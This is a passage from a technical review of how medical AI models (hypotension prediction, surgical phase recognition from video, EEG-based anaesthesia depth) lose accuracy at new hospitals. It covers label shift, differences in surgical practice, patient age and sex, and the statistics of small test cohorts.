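true share = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If hypotension follows 10% of the moments at which the model makes a prediction, this gives

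(0.89 × 0.10) / (0.89 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90) = 0.089 / 0.341 ≈ 26%

At a hospital where it follows only 3% of them, the result is

(0.89 × 0.03) / (0.89 × 0.03 + 0.28 × 0.97) = 0.027 / 0.298 ≈ 9%

This is pure label shift. The model detects the same fraction of events at both hospitals, but one alarm in four is true at the first, compared with one in eleven at the second. The second hospital also has only slightly fewer alarms. With one prediction a minute, the model would be in alarm for about 18 minutes of every hour there and 20 at the first hospital, because most alarms come from the many moments when no event is about to happen.

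The hospital can raise the alarm threshold, but the model would then miss more events. It would need a specificity of about 92% to get back to 26% true alarms at a prevalence of 3%. Zhu's decision-tree model, for example, had a specificity of 0.91 and a sensitivity of 0.74 in Nanjing. At the same prevalence, about 21% of its alarms would be true, and it would miss about a quarter of the events.

Differences in prevalence like these are realistic. Chaari and colleagues' published results imply that about 15% of the examples were positive in Stockholm, 8% in the matched Seoul group and 6% in the other. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the network caught only 39% of the events in Stockholm and 66% in the matched Seoul group. Yet 26% of its alarms were true in Stockholm, compared with 22% in Seoul, because more of the examples there were positive. A hospital that compared the two networks by their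 share of true alarms would therefore choose the one that missed most of the hypotensive events.

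## Do models that read surgical video face the same gap?

Models that recognise the phases of an operation also lose accuracy at a new hospital. In tests on gastric bypass and prostate surgery, networks trained elsewhere were 13 to 30 percentage points less accurate at labelling video frames than a network trained on the hospital's own videos. These losses cannot be compared directly with errors in BIS points or with AUROCs. Videos also differ in the surgeon's technique and in the judgement of the person who labelled the phases, two sources of difference that signal data mostly lacks.

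### From single images to a sequence of phases

Most phase-recognition models, like that of Bar and colleagues, have two stages. An image network processes the video, usually at one frame per second, and a temporal model combines its output over time. The second stage is necessary because single images are ambiguous. In *Surgical Phase Recognition* (Kirtac, Aydin and colleagues, 2022), the image network alone labelled 69% of frames correctly, and adding a temporal model raised this to 83%.

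A common temporal model is a stack of filters that combine frames at growing distances. If each filter covers three frames and the spacing between them doubles from layer to layer, ten layers reach back

2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 2,046 seconds

or about 34 minutes. A model for use during surgery can only use past frames, while one that analyses finished recordings can use later frames too.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of frames that the model assigns to the correct phase, but it hides failures on short phases. If clipping takes 2 minutes of a 60-minute operation, a model that never recognises clipping can still be 97% accurate. Researchers also calculate recall (the share of a phase's frames that the model finds) and the F1 score for each phase, then average over phases. *Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery* (2025) distinguishes these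 phase-level scores from accuracy over all frames and accuracy averaged over operations.

### Cholec80 and five years of operations in Bern

Cholec80, the Strasbourg gallbladder dataset, deliberately excludes videos with phases that do not occur regularly. To see what this leaves out, Kirtac and colleagues collected every available gallbladder video recorded at the university hospital in Bern between January 2014 and May 2019, including emergencies and teaching cases. The 384 operations had a median length of 54 minutes, compared with 34 in Cholec80, and the longest took more than six hours.

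Many of the videos contained phases that Cholec80 does not define. Surgeons X-rayed the bile ducts in 47 operations, drained an inflamed gallbladder in 26 and took a liver biopsy in 18. In 68, they also performed a different procedure, such as removing part of the liver. These additional procedures typically lasted 82 minutes. A model trained on Cholec80 has no labels for any of this, so if a video contains 54 minutes of gallbladder surgery and 82 minutes of another procedure, the model can label at most 40% of it correctly.

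The order of phases differed too. In Cholec80, clipping and cutting is always followed by dissection of the gallbladder from the liver. In Bern, dissection came next in only 63% of transitions out of the cutting phase, and most of the others went back to an earlier phase. Gallbladder retraction, when the surgeon pulls the organ out of the body, is always the last phase in Cholec80, but surgeons in Bern mostly cleaned the operating area afterwards. A temporal model that learned Cholec80's order would predict that the operation is over just as the cleaning begins. This is concept shift, because the same sequence of events implies a different next phase.

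Kirtac and colleagues trained existing types of network on 269 of the Bern videos and tested them on 77 others, so they did not test direct transfer. The best accuracy was 85%. They report that accuracy was about 7 points lower than in published results on Cholec80, and precision and recall were almost 20 points lower. This gap measures how much harder the Bern operations are, even for a model trained locally. The temporal model they examined most closely had recall above 76% for the main phases, such as dissection, but much lower recall for the rare ones. The test set contained only four liver biopsies and five drainages, so the scores for those two phases are very uncertain.

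Researchers can also misjudge which network is best because of the dataset they choose. In Bern, a newer network was slightly more accurate overall than this temporal model (84% against 83%), but it missed nearly all the liver biopsy frames. The temporal model's recall for that phase was 28 times higher. Cholec80 has no biopsies, so testing on it could not reveal this weakness.

### Gastric bypass in Bern and Strasbourg

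Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tested direct transfer in *Challenges in multi-centric generalization*, using 70 gastric bypass videos from Bern and 70 from Strasbourg. They used 40 videos from each hospital for training, 10 for tuning and 20 for testing. Two experienced surgeons labelled all the videos with the same scheme of 12 phases and 46 finer steps. The table shows the full two-stage network's results for phases.

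| Trained on | Accuracy in Strasbourg | F1 in Strasbourg | Accuracy in Bern | F1 in Bern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strasbourg | 90.2% | 79.9% | 72.4% | 39.1% |
| Bern | 64.4% | 33.1% | 85.3% | 62.4% |
| Both | 90.2% | 81.9% | 85.6% | 60.6% |

The Bern network was 26 points less accurate than the local network on the same Strasbourg patients, and the Strasbourg network was 13 points less accurate than the local one in Bern. The F1 score was 47 points lower in Strasbourg and 23 points lower in Bern, which means the transferred networks often failed on the shorter phases. Accuracy on the finer steps was 33 points lower in Strasbourg and 19 points lower in Bern.

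The hospitals do the operation differently. Surgeons in Strasbourg routinely divide the omentum, a fatty apron over the bowel, and close two gaps in the tissue that holds the bowel. Surgeons in Bern often skip these phases, and their operations are 38 minutes shorter on average. The Bern network was therefore trained on few examples of phases that occur in nearly every Strasbourg operation, which may explain why it lost more accuracy.

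Lavanchy and colleagues suggest that the losses occur because the images look different and the phases come in a different order. When the image network was used alone, without a temporal model, transfer reduced accuracy by 25 points in Strasbourg and 18 in Bern. Adding the temporal model left the loss in Strasbourg almost unchanged and reduced the one in Bern to 13 points. So most of the loss arises in classifying single images, which doesn't depend on the order of phases. This doesn't prove that cameras and lighting are the cause, because different instruments and techniques also change single images, and some phases were rare in the Bern training videos.

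A network trained on videos from both hospitals was about as accurate at each hospital as the network trained only on that hospital's videos. It had twice as many training videos as each local network, but the same number from each hospital. One network can evidently learn both styles of surgery if it trains on examples of both.

### Prostate surgery in London, Milan and Beijing

The newest direct-transfer test found similar losses. In *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network separately on recordings of robot-assisted prostate removals from three hospitals, with 28 to 30 recordings from each. They then tested the Milan and Beijing networks, without changes, on nine London recordings.

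| Trained in | Accuracy at home | Accuracy in London | Average error in phase duration, London |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London | 93.0% | 93.0% | 1.3 minutes |
| Milan | 87.1% | 72.3% | 4.6 minutes |
| Beijing | 89.4% | 62.7% | 6.8 minutes |

With nine recordings, the confidence intervals are wide, at 64 to 79% for Milan and 56 to 69% for Beijing. Both are still far below the London network's 89 to 96%, so the loss is probably not due to chance in which patients were chosen. The difference between Milan and Beijing is less certain. Liu and colleagues also trained each network only once, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

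The two transferred networks failed on different phases. The Beijing network found 97% of the frames in which London surgeons freed the bladder from the surrounding tissue, while the Milan network found 55%. The Milan network found 49% of the frames showing dissection behind the bladder neck, and the Beijing network found 13%. A hospital could not tell from overall accuracy which parts of the timeline to distrust.

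High recall can also be misleading. The Beijing network found nearly all of the bladder mobilisation partly because it gave that label to much of the next phase. It estimated 26 minutes for a phase that lasted 17. If a hospital used these times to compare surgeons' speed, the network's errors would distort the comparison.

Surgeons at the three hospitals performed the phases of the operation in different orders. All 39 London recordings followed the same order. In Milan, surgeons dissected behind the bladder neck before freeing the bladder in all 40 recordings. In 27 of the 35 Beijing recordings, they reached the tip of the prostate before cutting through the front of the bladder neck, which never happened in London. Liu and colleagues can't say how much of the loss these differences caused, because the training data and image networks also differed.

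### A challenge with three German hospitals

PhaKIR, a 2024 competition on gallbladder videos, is weaker evidence than its results first suggest because every hospital in the test set also supplied training videos. *Comparative validation of surgical phase recognition, instrument keypoint estimation* (Rueckert, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) used videos of nine operations from a university hospital in Munich, two from Heidelberg and two from the smaller Weilheim-Schongau hospital. Teams received six Munich videos and one from each of the other hospitals for training, and the remaining five videos formed the test set.

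Averaged over seven teams, the F1 score was 55% on the three Munich videos, 46% on the Heidelberg video and 36% on the one from Weilheim-Schongau. Rueckert and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the small share of training data from those two hospitals and conclude that generalisation to unseen clinical environments remains unsolved. With only one test patient from each, however, the effect of the hospital can't be separated from the difficulty of the individual operation. The F1 score on one Munich video was only 44%, lower than on the Heidelberg video. The winning team's network scored 78% in Heidelberg, above its Munich average of 75%, but only 42% in Weilheim-Schongau.

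The difficulty of an operation can affect accuracy this much. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes a model trained and tested on videos of gallbladder removals from the same five hospitals. The model's accuracy fell from 92% for the simplest operations to 81% for the most complex. Accuracy could therefore drop several points at a hospital that takes more emergencies, even if its cameras and techniques matched those in the training data.

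Local habits influenced both the competition's test and one of its models. The organisers dropped a fourteenth video because its instruments differed too much from the others, which removed the kind of case that a model has to handle at a new hospital. The second-placed team added a rule that labelled the first 80 seconds of every video "preparation" and never allowed that label after 20 minutes. This may have helped in Germany, but it would mislabel any preparation that continued past 20 minutes at another hospital.

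The competition's public dataset, described in *Video Dataset for Surgical Phase, Keypoint, and Instrument Recognition in Laparoscopic Surgery* (2025), contains eight operations, enough to try out a method but far too few to measure a domain gap.

### Cameras, surgeons and annotators

Image differences are the closest equivalent to the amplifier differences in EEG. The Bern bypass videos have 720 × 576 pixels, and Lavanchy and colleagues resized all the Strasbourg videos to 854 × 480. If software squeezed both into a square, as Kirtac and colleagues did with their videos, and the original pixels are square, a round object would become an oval 80% as wide as it is high in the Bern images and 56% in the Strasbourg images. Cropping or padding the frames to a square first would avoid this. Differences in colour, lighting and instruments are harder to correct. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study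 by Ueki and colleagues in which accuracy fell substantially when a prostatectomy model was moved from one surgical robot to another.

Surgeons can use different techniques even with the same equipment. Liu and colleagues also cite Konnai and colleagues, who found that a model was less accurate when applied to recordings of different surgeons. Correcting the images cannot help a model recognize a phase that the surgeons in its training videos never performed.

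Labels are a third source of error because annotators sometimes disagree on when one phase ends and the next begins. If two annotators place each of the six phase changes in a 34-minute gallbladder operation 30 seconds apart, they disagree on 3 minutes, or 9% of the video. Disagreement was similar in the five-hospital study, where surgeons agreed with each other on 90% of the video on average, and the model agreed with them on 89%. A hospital whose own surgeons label the test videos cannot expect much more than 90% agreement from any model.

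For *Rethinking Generalization Performance of Surgical Phase Recognition with Expert-Generated Annotations*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2021) had specialists revise the labels of 24 Cholec80 videos. Most disagreements were near the phase changes. The researchers then trained three types of network on the original labels and on two revised versions. New labels improved one network by less than 2 points, based on the six results behind a published average, although the average itself suggests 7. For the other two networks, the average rose or fell by about 2 points. The networks were probably tested on the same version of the labels they were trained on, so training on one surgeon's labels and testing on another's could lower performance more.

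Different phase definitions have a larger effect than imprecise boundaries. Cholec80 treats clipping and cutting as one phase, while Kirtac and colleagues made them two because Bern surgeons often went back and forth between them. The two Heidelberg videos already had phase labels from an earlier competition, reported in *Comparative Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Surgical Workflow and Skill Analysis* (2021), but Rueckert and colleagues relabelled them to match the other hospitals' videos. Differences in labelling can hardly explain the losses in the bypass and prostate studies, though. The same two surgeons labelled both bypass datasets, and the prostate study used one set of phase definitions, although it did not measure how well its annotators agreed.

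### Have large pretrained video models narrowed the gap?

Several groups now pretrain large networks on surgical video from many procedures, mostly without phase labels, and then adapt them to a task. In *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures*, Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network called ZEN on 4.3 million frames from more than 21 procedures. After fine-tuning, ZEN recognised phases better than earlier surgical models on Cholec80, the bypass videos from Bern and Strasbourg, and a set of hysterectomies. It was also competitive when it had only one to five labelled training videos. In *SurgBench*, Wei, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining on 53 million surgical frames improved results on procedures that were not in the pretraining data.

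These are real advances, but a model that handles a new procedure well may still perform poorly at a new hospital. ZEN's phase-recognition scores come from networks adapted with labelled videos from the same dataset as the test videos. The scores show that a hospital may need fewer labels of its own, which matters for anyone who plans to fine-tune on a new centre's videos, as Bar and colleagues did. They don't measure how a network adapted in Bern would perform in Strasbourg.

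*Large-Small Model Collaboration for Zero-Shot Surgical Phase Recognition* (2026) addresses that question more directly. It reports that small specialised networks transfer poorly, while large pretrained ones transfer better but predict inconsistently over time. Combining the two improved accuracy by 25 to 43% over PeskaVLP, a large model, without any labels from the new setting. PeskaVLP is a weak baseline, though, and a network fully trained on local data would be harder to beat.

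Variety in the labelled training data may matter as much as the size of the network. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sui and colleagues in which models trained on gallbladder videos from several centres lost relatively little accuracy at hospitals outside the training data. The external tests of *Surg-R1* (2026), a large model that also gives reasons for its answers, include gallbladder videos from three Chinese hospitals and from Strasbourg. The Strasbourg videos are an external test only for a model that was not trained on Cholec80, which comes from the same hospital.

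The bypass videos are public, so a direct test would be easy to run. A group could fine-tune ZEN on the Bern videos alone, test it on videos from Strasbourg, and compare it with a version fine-tuned on the Strasbourg videos. If the difference were much smaller than the 26 points that Lavanchy and colleagues found, pretraining would have narrowed the gap.

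## How do differences in age and sex affect the results?

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because the patients are different, even if the equipment and the staff's habits are the same. Age and sex are the easiest differences to compare, since nearly every study records them. In VitalDB, the mix of ages and sexes depends on which patients a study selects. In *Machine Learning Methods for the Prediction of Intraoperative Hypotension with Biosignal Waveforms*, Shim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used the 2,611 adults with four complete waveforms and full clinical data. Chaari and colleagues used one group matched to their Stockholm patients and another with different operations. The ages below are means, except in Nanjing.

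| Cohort | Size | Age | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTUH, Taiwan | 24 | 44.5 | 58% |
| VitalDB, selected by Shim and colleagues | 2,611 | 59.8 | 44% |
| VitalDB, matched to Stockholm | 438 | 61.8 | 38% |
| VitalDB, other operations | 1,526 | 58.8 | 39% |
| Karolinska, Stockholm | 419 | 63.5 | 57% |
| Nanjing | 319,699 | 54 (median) | 51% |

The 24 Taiwanese patients were on average about 15 years younger than those in Seoul. If their ages followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 12.9 years, about 3 of them were 60 or older, compared with roughly half of the Seoul patients. The Stockholm and Seoul patients were similar in age, but their proportions of men and women differed a lot.

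### How ageing changes the EEG and the BIS

The EEG under anaesthesia gets weaker with age. In *The Ageing Brain*, Purdon, Pavone and colleagues (2015) analysed recordings from 155 patients aged 18 to 90, 60 of whom received propofol and 95 sevoflurane. According to the review *Electroencephalogram Features of Perioperative Neurocognitive Disorders in Elderly Patients*, they found that power, measured over two minutes of stable anaesthesia, fell with age at all frequencies, and that the alpha rhythm lost the most.

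In *The effect of age on electroencephalogram measures of anesthesia hypnosis* (2022), Biggs, Boncompte and colleagues examined the moment when patients stop responding. They gave 30 patients in Santiago a slow infusion of propofol and tested every 30 seconds whether the patient still responded to a voice, a gentle shake or a touch of the eyelashes.

| At loss of response | Under 65 (18 patients) | 65 and over (12 patients) |
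| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS | 59 | 77 |
| Total EEG power (μV²) | 365 | 59 |
| Alpha power (μV² per Hz) | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Estimated propofol in the brain (μg/ml) | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The sixfold difference in total power is large for a network that uses absolute signal strength. On the decibel scale it comes to

10 × log₁₀(365 / 59) ≈ 7.9 dB

That is about five times the 1.6 dB that a 20% gain error adds. The younger patients varied widely, and a few with very strong EEG signals may have raised the group's average. Alpha power fell less than total power, the opposite of what Purdon and colleagues found. They measured the EEG during stable anaesthesia, while Biggs and colleagues measured it during the onset, so the effect of age may depend on the phase of the operation.

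The BIS values matter more for patients because an anaesthetist who aims for the usual range of 40 to 60 may give an older patient too much anaesthetic. The typical older patient had already stopped responding at a BIS of 77, which normally counts as light sedation. Biggs and colleagues cite a study in which older patients kept in the usual range were up to ten times more likely than younger ones to show burst suppression, an alternation of strong and nearly flat EEG that indicates very deep anaesthesia.

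With only 12 older patients, the exact size of the BIS difference is uncertain. The EEG measurements are also flawed, because the recorder took 89 samples per second for 11 of the 12 older patients and 178 for everyone else. This doesn't affect the BIS values, which came from a separate monitor. In *Impact of age on the reliability of GE Entropy™ module indices*, the main index of GE's Entropy monitor also rose with age, by 0.13% per year of age during steady anaesthesia.

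As with ketamine, a network that predicts BIS accurately would reproduce the monitor's misleading value. Its BIS error could therefore be the same in old and young patients even if its output understated the depth of anaesthesia in the older ones.

The difference is greater still in small children. *EEG Dynamics in Children Before, During and After General Anesthesia* reports that, at similar concentrations of sevoflurane, alpha and beta waves (beta being the next faster rhythm) were almost absent in anaesthetised infants but strong in older children. The biggest change came at around six months of age. Shim and colleagues' selection steps imply that at most 300 of VitalDB's 6,388 operations were on children, so a network trained on VitalDB gets very few examples of such EEG.

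### Doses, waking times and stiffer arteries

Older patients need less anaesthetic. According to the review *Ageing and anaesthetic sensitivity*, the concentration of inhaled anaesthetic that stops half of patients from moving at a surgical stimulus falls by about 6% per decade after the age of 40. An 80-year-old would need about 0.94⁴ ≈ 78% of the concentration that a 40-year-old needs. Anaesthetists adjust the dose for age. In *Differences in the EEG Power Spectrum and Cross-Frequency Coupling Patterns*, the team did this with sevoflurane, so the 21 younger patients received slightly more than the 20 older ones. Recordings from routine care therefore mix the effect of age on the brain with the effect of a different dose, and two hospitals may adjust the dose differently.

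Rahe and Schultz (2025), in *Age- and sex-specific differences in propofol consumption and extubation time*, measured the doses that 876 patients in 46 clinics and practices received at a similar EEG depth. The total propofol dose fell with age in both sexes, but faster in women. Their regression gives the average difference between women and men in milligrams per kilogram per hour as

1.54 − 0.022 × age

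At age 30, women received about 0.9 more than men, a noticeable difference when the average dose was 6.8. At 60, the difference given by the formula is only 0.2. When Rahe and Schultz compared the sexes within age groups, the difference was statistically significant only up to age 40.

Waking times also varied with sex and age. Anaesthetists removed the breathing tube a median of 8 minutes after stopping propofol in women and 10 minutes in men, and slightly later in older patients. A network that predicts when BIS will reach 60 may therefore be less accurate at a hospital with a different mix of ages and sexes, even if it estimates the current BIS equally well.

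Age affects blood-pressure models through the arteries, which stiffen over the years. A stiff artery expands less with each heartbeat, so the peak (systolic) pressure rises and the lowest (diastolic) pressure falls. The mean lies roughly a third of the way up from the diastolic to the systolic value. For a younger patient with a pressure of 120/80 and an older one with 150/65, this gives

80 + (120 − 80) / 3 ≈ 93 mmHg

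65 + (150 − 65) / 3 ≈ 93 mmHg

A younger and an older patient can have the same mean arterial pressure but very different pressure waveforms. A model that uses only the mean receives the same input for both. A waveform model trained on younger patients could mistake the older patient's stiff arteries for a change in circulation.

Errors in handling the data can also depend on age. Zhu and colleagues filled in some missing mean pressures from the systolic and diastolic values, but the formula in their paper gives the two-thirds weight to the systolic pressure instead of the diastolic. This may only be a misprint. If the software used the same formula, it would give 107 mmHg for the younger patient above and 122 mmHg for the older one, which are about 13 and 28 mmHg too high.

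### Sex differences that the EEG may miss

Women seem to be somewhat more resistant to anaesthetics, but the evidence is mixed. The clearest experiment is in *Hormonal basis of sex differences in anesthetic sensitivity* (2024) by Andrzej Wasilczuk and colleagues. According to Medical Xpress (2024), testosterone made mice more sensitive to anaesthetics, and anaesthetised male mice had more activity in brain regions that promote natural sleep. The team also studied 30 human volunteers. After identical exposure, the women woke in just under 30 minutes on average and the men in about 45, according to the magazine Nautilus.

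The EEG showed no sex difference in either mice or people. Wasilczuk and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual EEG measures of depth of anesthesia do not reflect women's greater resistance to anesthetics. With 30 volunteers, they could easily have missed a small difference, but any difference they missed would have to be small compared with the 15-minute difference in time to wake.

Clinical studies show the same pattern, but less consistently. The review *Genetic Variation and Sex-Based Differences* cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which women had 38% higher odds of remembering part of an operation (95% confidence interval 9 to 75%). It also cites a trial of 6,041 patients that found no difference. Rahe and Schultz suspect that results differ partly because studies combine all ages, which would hide an effect limited to younger women.

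If Wasilczuk and colleagues are right, a network could match the BIS monitor equally well in both sexes while the network and the monitor both fail to detect lighter anaesthesia in women. Only a test against patients' responsiveness would reveal this error.

### Separating case mix from other causes

A model's average error may be higher at a hospital with older patients because the hospital has more patients in the age groups the model already handled badly in Seoul, or because the model does worse than in Seoul on patients of the same age. Standardisation separates the two effects by averaging the internal test's errors for each age group, weighted by the local age mix.

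Say the MAE in the internal test is 3.5 BIS points for patients under 60 and 5.0 for those aged 60 and over. These numbers are invented for the example. With equal shares of both groups, the average is

0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 5.0 = 4.25

At a hospital where 80% of patients are 60 or older, the same model with the same error in each group would have an average of

0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 5.0 = 4.70

If the error in the local test is 5.5, it has risen by 1.25 points. The age mix accounts for 0.45 points of this, and the remaining 0.8 comes from other causes, such as a different amplifier, different drugs, or patient characteristics other than age.

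To narrow down those causes, the hospital also needs its own errors by age group. Its average error of 5.5 could come from errors of 4.3 for younger patients and 5.8 for older ones. The model would then be 0.8 points worse for both groups, which would suggest a fault in the recording. The same average could also come from errors of 3.5 and 6.0. In that case the model would be no worse for younger patients but a full point worse for older ones, so the hospital should look for something that mainly affects older patients, such as a different choice of drug.

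In that second case, the split also depends on which age mix one uses. With Seoul's equal shares, the local errors of 3.5 and 6.0 average 4.75. This is 0.5 above the Seoul result, so the other 0.75 of the total rise would be attributed to age mix. A hospital that wants to know how much worse the model is on its own patients should use its own mix, which gives an increase of 0.8.

The shares must also match how a study averages its errors. Kavuncu and colleagues average over 313,828 windows of EEG, so a patient with a six-hour operation counts about six times as much as one with a one-hour operation. Standardising their figure would therefore require the share of windows that come from older patients rather than the share of patients who are older. The standardised RMSE is the square root of the weighted average of the groups' mean squared errors.

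Averaging the AUROCs of the age groups doesn't give the overall AUROC, because a mixed cohort also contains pairs of patients from different age groups. Suppose a model predicts a hypotension risk of 0.3 for a younger patient who becomes hypotensive and 0.1 for one who doesn't. For the corresponding older patients, it predicts 0.8 and 0.5. The AUROC is 1 within each age group. In the combined cohort, the younger patient with hypotension ranks below the older patient without it, so the model correctly orders only three of the four pairs of a patient with hypotension and one without, and the AUROC is 0.75. A change in the age mix can therefore raise or lower the overall AUROC even if the AUROC within every age group stays the same.

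Standardising the comparison between Seoul and Taiwan would require errors by age group, but Kavuncu and colleagues give only AUROCs for their subgroups. With the invented errors above, a cohort with 3 older patients in 24 would have an expected error of 3.7, compared with 4.25 in Seoul. If the real network is also worse on older patients, the young Taiwanese cohort should have lowered its error, and the loss of accuracy from other causes would be larger than the observed rise of 1.4 points.

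### Accuracy by age group

The most useful test of age comes from Chaari and colleagues' study of hypotension. They combined their Swedish and Korean patients and trained one network on the 1,079 patients aged 18 to 55 and another on the 783 aged 67 and over. They excluded patients aged 56 to 66 to sharpen the contrast. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trained on | Tested on 18 to 55 | Tested on 67 and over |
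| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 to 55 | 0.809 | 0.750 |
| 67 and over | 0.802 | 0.749 |

The age of the training patients made almost no difference. On younger test patients, the network trained on older people had an AUROC 0.007 lower than the one trained on younger people, which is within the margin of error. But both networks, including the one trained on older people, had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.06 lower on older patients than on younger ones. A hospital with an older population can therefore expect a lower AUROC even if the network transfers well.

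Chaari and colleagues suggest that older patients have more complex or variable signals. Part of the difference between age groups may come from combining the hospitals' data. The Swedish patients were older on average and much harder to predict, so they probably made up a larger share of the older group. Repeating the age comparison within each hospital would test this. Chaari and colleagues did not compare men and women.

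They did repeat their main test using only patients with mild systemic disease, the largest group at both hospitals. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.015 in any cohort and remained far lower in Stockholm (0.63) than in Seoul (0.79). The Swedish patients' poorer health therefore explains little of the difference between the hospitals. This method, called restriction, is cruder than standardisation because it discards patients, but it works for AUROCs.

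Zhu and colleagues compared patients under 65 with those aged 65 and over and report little difference in performance in either Nanjing or Seoul. This seems to contradict Chaari and colleagues, but the two tests differ. Zhu and colleagues divided patients at a single age, which weakens any contrast because people of 64 and 66 fell into different groups. Many of their positive examples also probably came from patients whose blood pressure was already low, and these are easy to predict at any age.

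Among the Seoul patients, Kavuncu and colleagues' network had similar AUROCs for anaesthetic depth in women and men, and in patients under and over 60. The team noted minor differences only between types of surgery and grades of illness, and did not report a similar comparison for the Taiwanese patients.

In *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested networks across a more extreme difference in age. They trained one network on recordings from a children's hospital and another on recordings from an adult hospital, both at Stanford, then tested each on the other hospital's patients. On 12-second clips, the AUROC fell by 0.26 when the network trained on children was tested on adults, but by only 0.04 when the network trained on adults was tested on children. On 60-second clips, the AUROC fell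 more for the network trained on adults, by 0.14 compared with 0.07 for the network trained on children.

Each test set had only about 250 clips, so the exact figures are uncertain. The groups also differed in ways other than age. The mix of annotators probably differed between the hospitals, and the children more often had seizures that involve the whole brain, which are easier to recognise in a short clip. When Saab and colleagues exchanged models with a hospital in Philadelphia instead, the losses were 0.04 and 0.24. The difference between children and adults therefore reduced performance about as much as a change of hospital.

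### Why stable AUROCs in Seoul prove little elsewhere

An age group's AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so an error shared by everyone in the group does not change it. If Kavuncu and colleagues' network overestimated BIS by exactly 4 points in every patient over 60, that group's AUROC would stay the same, but a BIS of 57 would appear as 61 and wrongly count as light anaesthesia. Subgroups also have little room to differ in AUROC for light anaesthesia, because the overall value in Seoul was already 0.99.

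The older and younger patients in Seoul also had the same monitors and anaesthetists, and the network had trained on both groups. At another hospital, age may be related differently to other factors, such as the choice of anaesthetic. *Repurposing electroencephalogram monitoring of general anaesthesia for building biomarkers of brain ageing* describes a model that estimates a patient's age from the EEG under propofol, and reports that the pattern it uses may not apply under sevoflurane. If a hospital gives propofol mostly to younger patients and sevoflurane mostly to older ones, a network could do badly on the older patients even if it performed the same for both age groups in Seoul.

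Wide age groups also hide differences. The group aged 60 and over includes both healthy 61-year-olds and frail 88-year-olds. If ages in VitalDB roughly follow a bell curve, fewer than one patient in ten is over 80. The result for this group would then mostly reflect patients in their sixties and seventies, and would be of little use to a hospital that often operates on the very old.

Sex is hard to separate from the type of operation. Gynaecology accounted for 23% of the operations in Stockholm and 5% of those in the matched Seoul group. Assuming that all gynaecological patients were women, removing them changes the comparison considerably:

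Stockholm: (240 − 97) / (419 − 97) ≈ 44% women

Seoul: (168 − 20) / (438 − 20) ≈ 35% women

The difference between the cohorts shrinks from 19 percentage points to 9, so about half of it came from a single department. If a model did worse on women in Stockholm, the type of surgery could be the reason, since 40% of the women there had gynaecological surgery, compared with 12% in Seoul. Comparing men and women only within general surgery would avoid most of this problem and still leave 297 patients in Stockholm and 416 in Seoul.

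### Do age and sex help as inputs?

How much it can help to give the model each patient's age and sex depends on the label. A BIS monitor calculates its score without using the patient's age, so a network trained to reproduce that score from the same EEG should gain little from having age as an input. The EEG also contains much information about age. With only four electrodes, the brain-ageing model estimated age under propofol about as well as earlier models that used 20 to 62.

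Age should help much more if the model has to estimate whether a patient is conscious. A model that knew the patient's age could learn that older patients stop responding at a higher BIS, but only if its training data included responsiveness.

Models that predict depth from drug doses also have good reason to include age and sex, as the network of He and colleagues does, but the benefit may be modest. In Rahe and Schultz's data, age and sex together explained only about 12% of the variation in propofol dose between patients. Rahe and Schultz mention alcohol, smoking, anxiety and other illnesses as possible causes of the rest.

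For hypotension, Shim and colleagues combined four waveforms with age, sex, other clinical information and blood tests, and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out VitalDB patients. They attribute their improvement over previous studies to the clinical information. That comparison is weak, because their examples without hypotension came from stretches of more than 20 minutes with no low blood pressure, which makes them easier to recognise. A fairer test would train the same model with and without the clinical information. Requiring the extra inputs also excluded 667 of the 3,278 patients with complete waveforms, because some of their clinical or laboratory data was missing.

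Saab and colleagues instead propose training the network both to detect seizures and to estimate the patient's age. This might teach it how the EEG changes with age without anyone having to enter the age later, but they did not test the idea.

Both approaches could backfire if the model uses age or sex as a stand-in for local practice. A model trained in Seoul might learn how women's blood pressure tends to behave during stomach and bowel surgery, and apply that pattern to gynaecological patients in Stockholm. When sex is an input, a hospital can check for such reliance by running the model twice on the same recordings, once with each sex entered, and comparing the predictions.

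## How far can a test on a few dozen local patients be trusted?

Many of the local cohorts in these studies are small, but a large number of recordings per patient can make them look bigger. The Taiwanese test by Kavuncu and colleagues covers 1,901 one-minute windows of EEG from only 24 patients. How much the result could vary by chance depends mainly on the number of patients.

### What 1,901 windows are worth

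Windows from the same patient tend to have similar errors. If a network overestimates a patient's BIS because of an unusual EEG, it will probably do so for much of the operation, and the fiftieth window will add little to what the first ten showed. The within-patient correlation r measures this similarity as the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between patients. It ranges from 0, where every window counts as new evidence, to 1, where all of a patient's windows have the same error and one window is as informative as all of them.

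With m windows per patient, the variance of the average error is larger than it would be for independent windows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × r

The Taiwanese test has 1,901 / 24 ≈ 79.2 windows per patient. Kavuncu and colleagues do not report r, so take 0.3 as an assumption:

1 + 78.2 × 0.3 ≈ 24.5

1,901 / 24.5 ≈ 78

The 1,901 windows then carry about as much information as 78 independent ones. Taking more windows from the same recordings would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of patients divided by r. Using all 33,000 or so available windows would raise it to only 80, while spreading the original 1,901 over 240 patients would raise it to about 620.

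The formula also assumes that every patient contributes the same number of windows. According to Kriplani and colleagues, the operations lasted 126 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 73 minutes. If the number of windows per patient varied as much, the 1,901 windows would provide only as much information as about 59 independent ones.

### A confidence interval for the Taiwanese error

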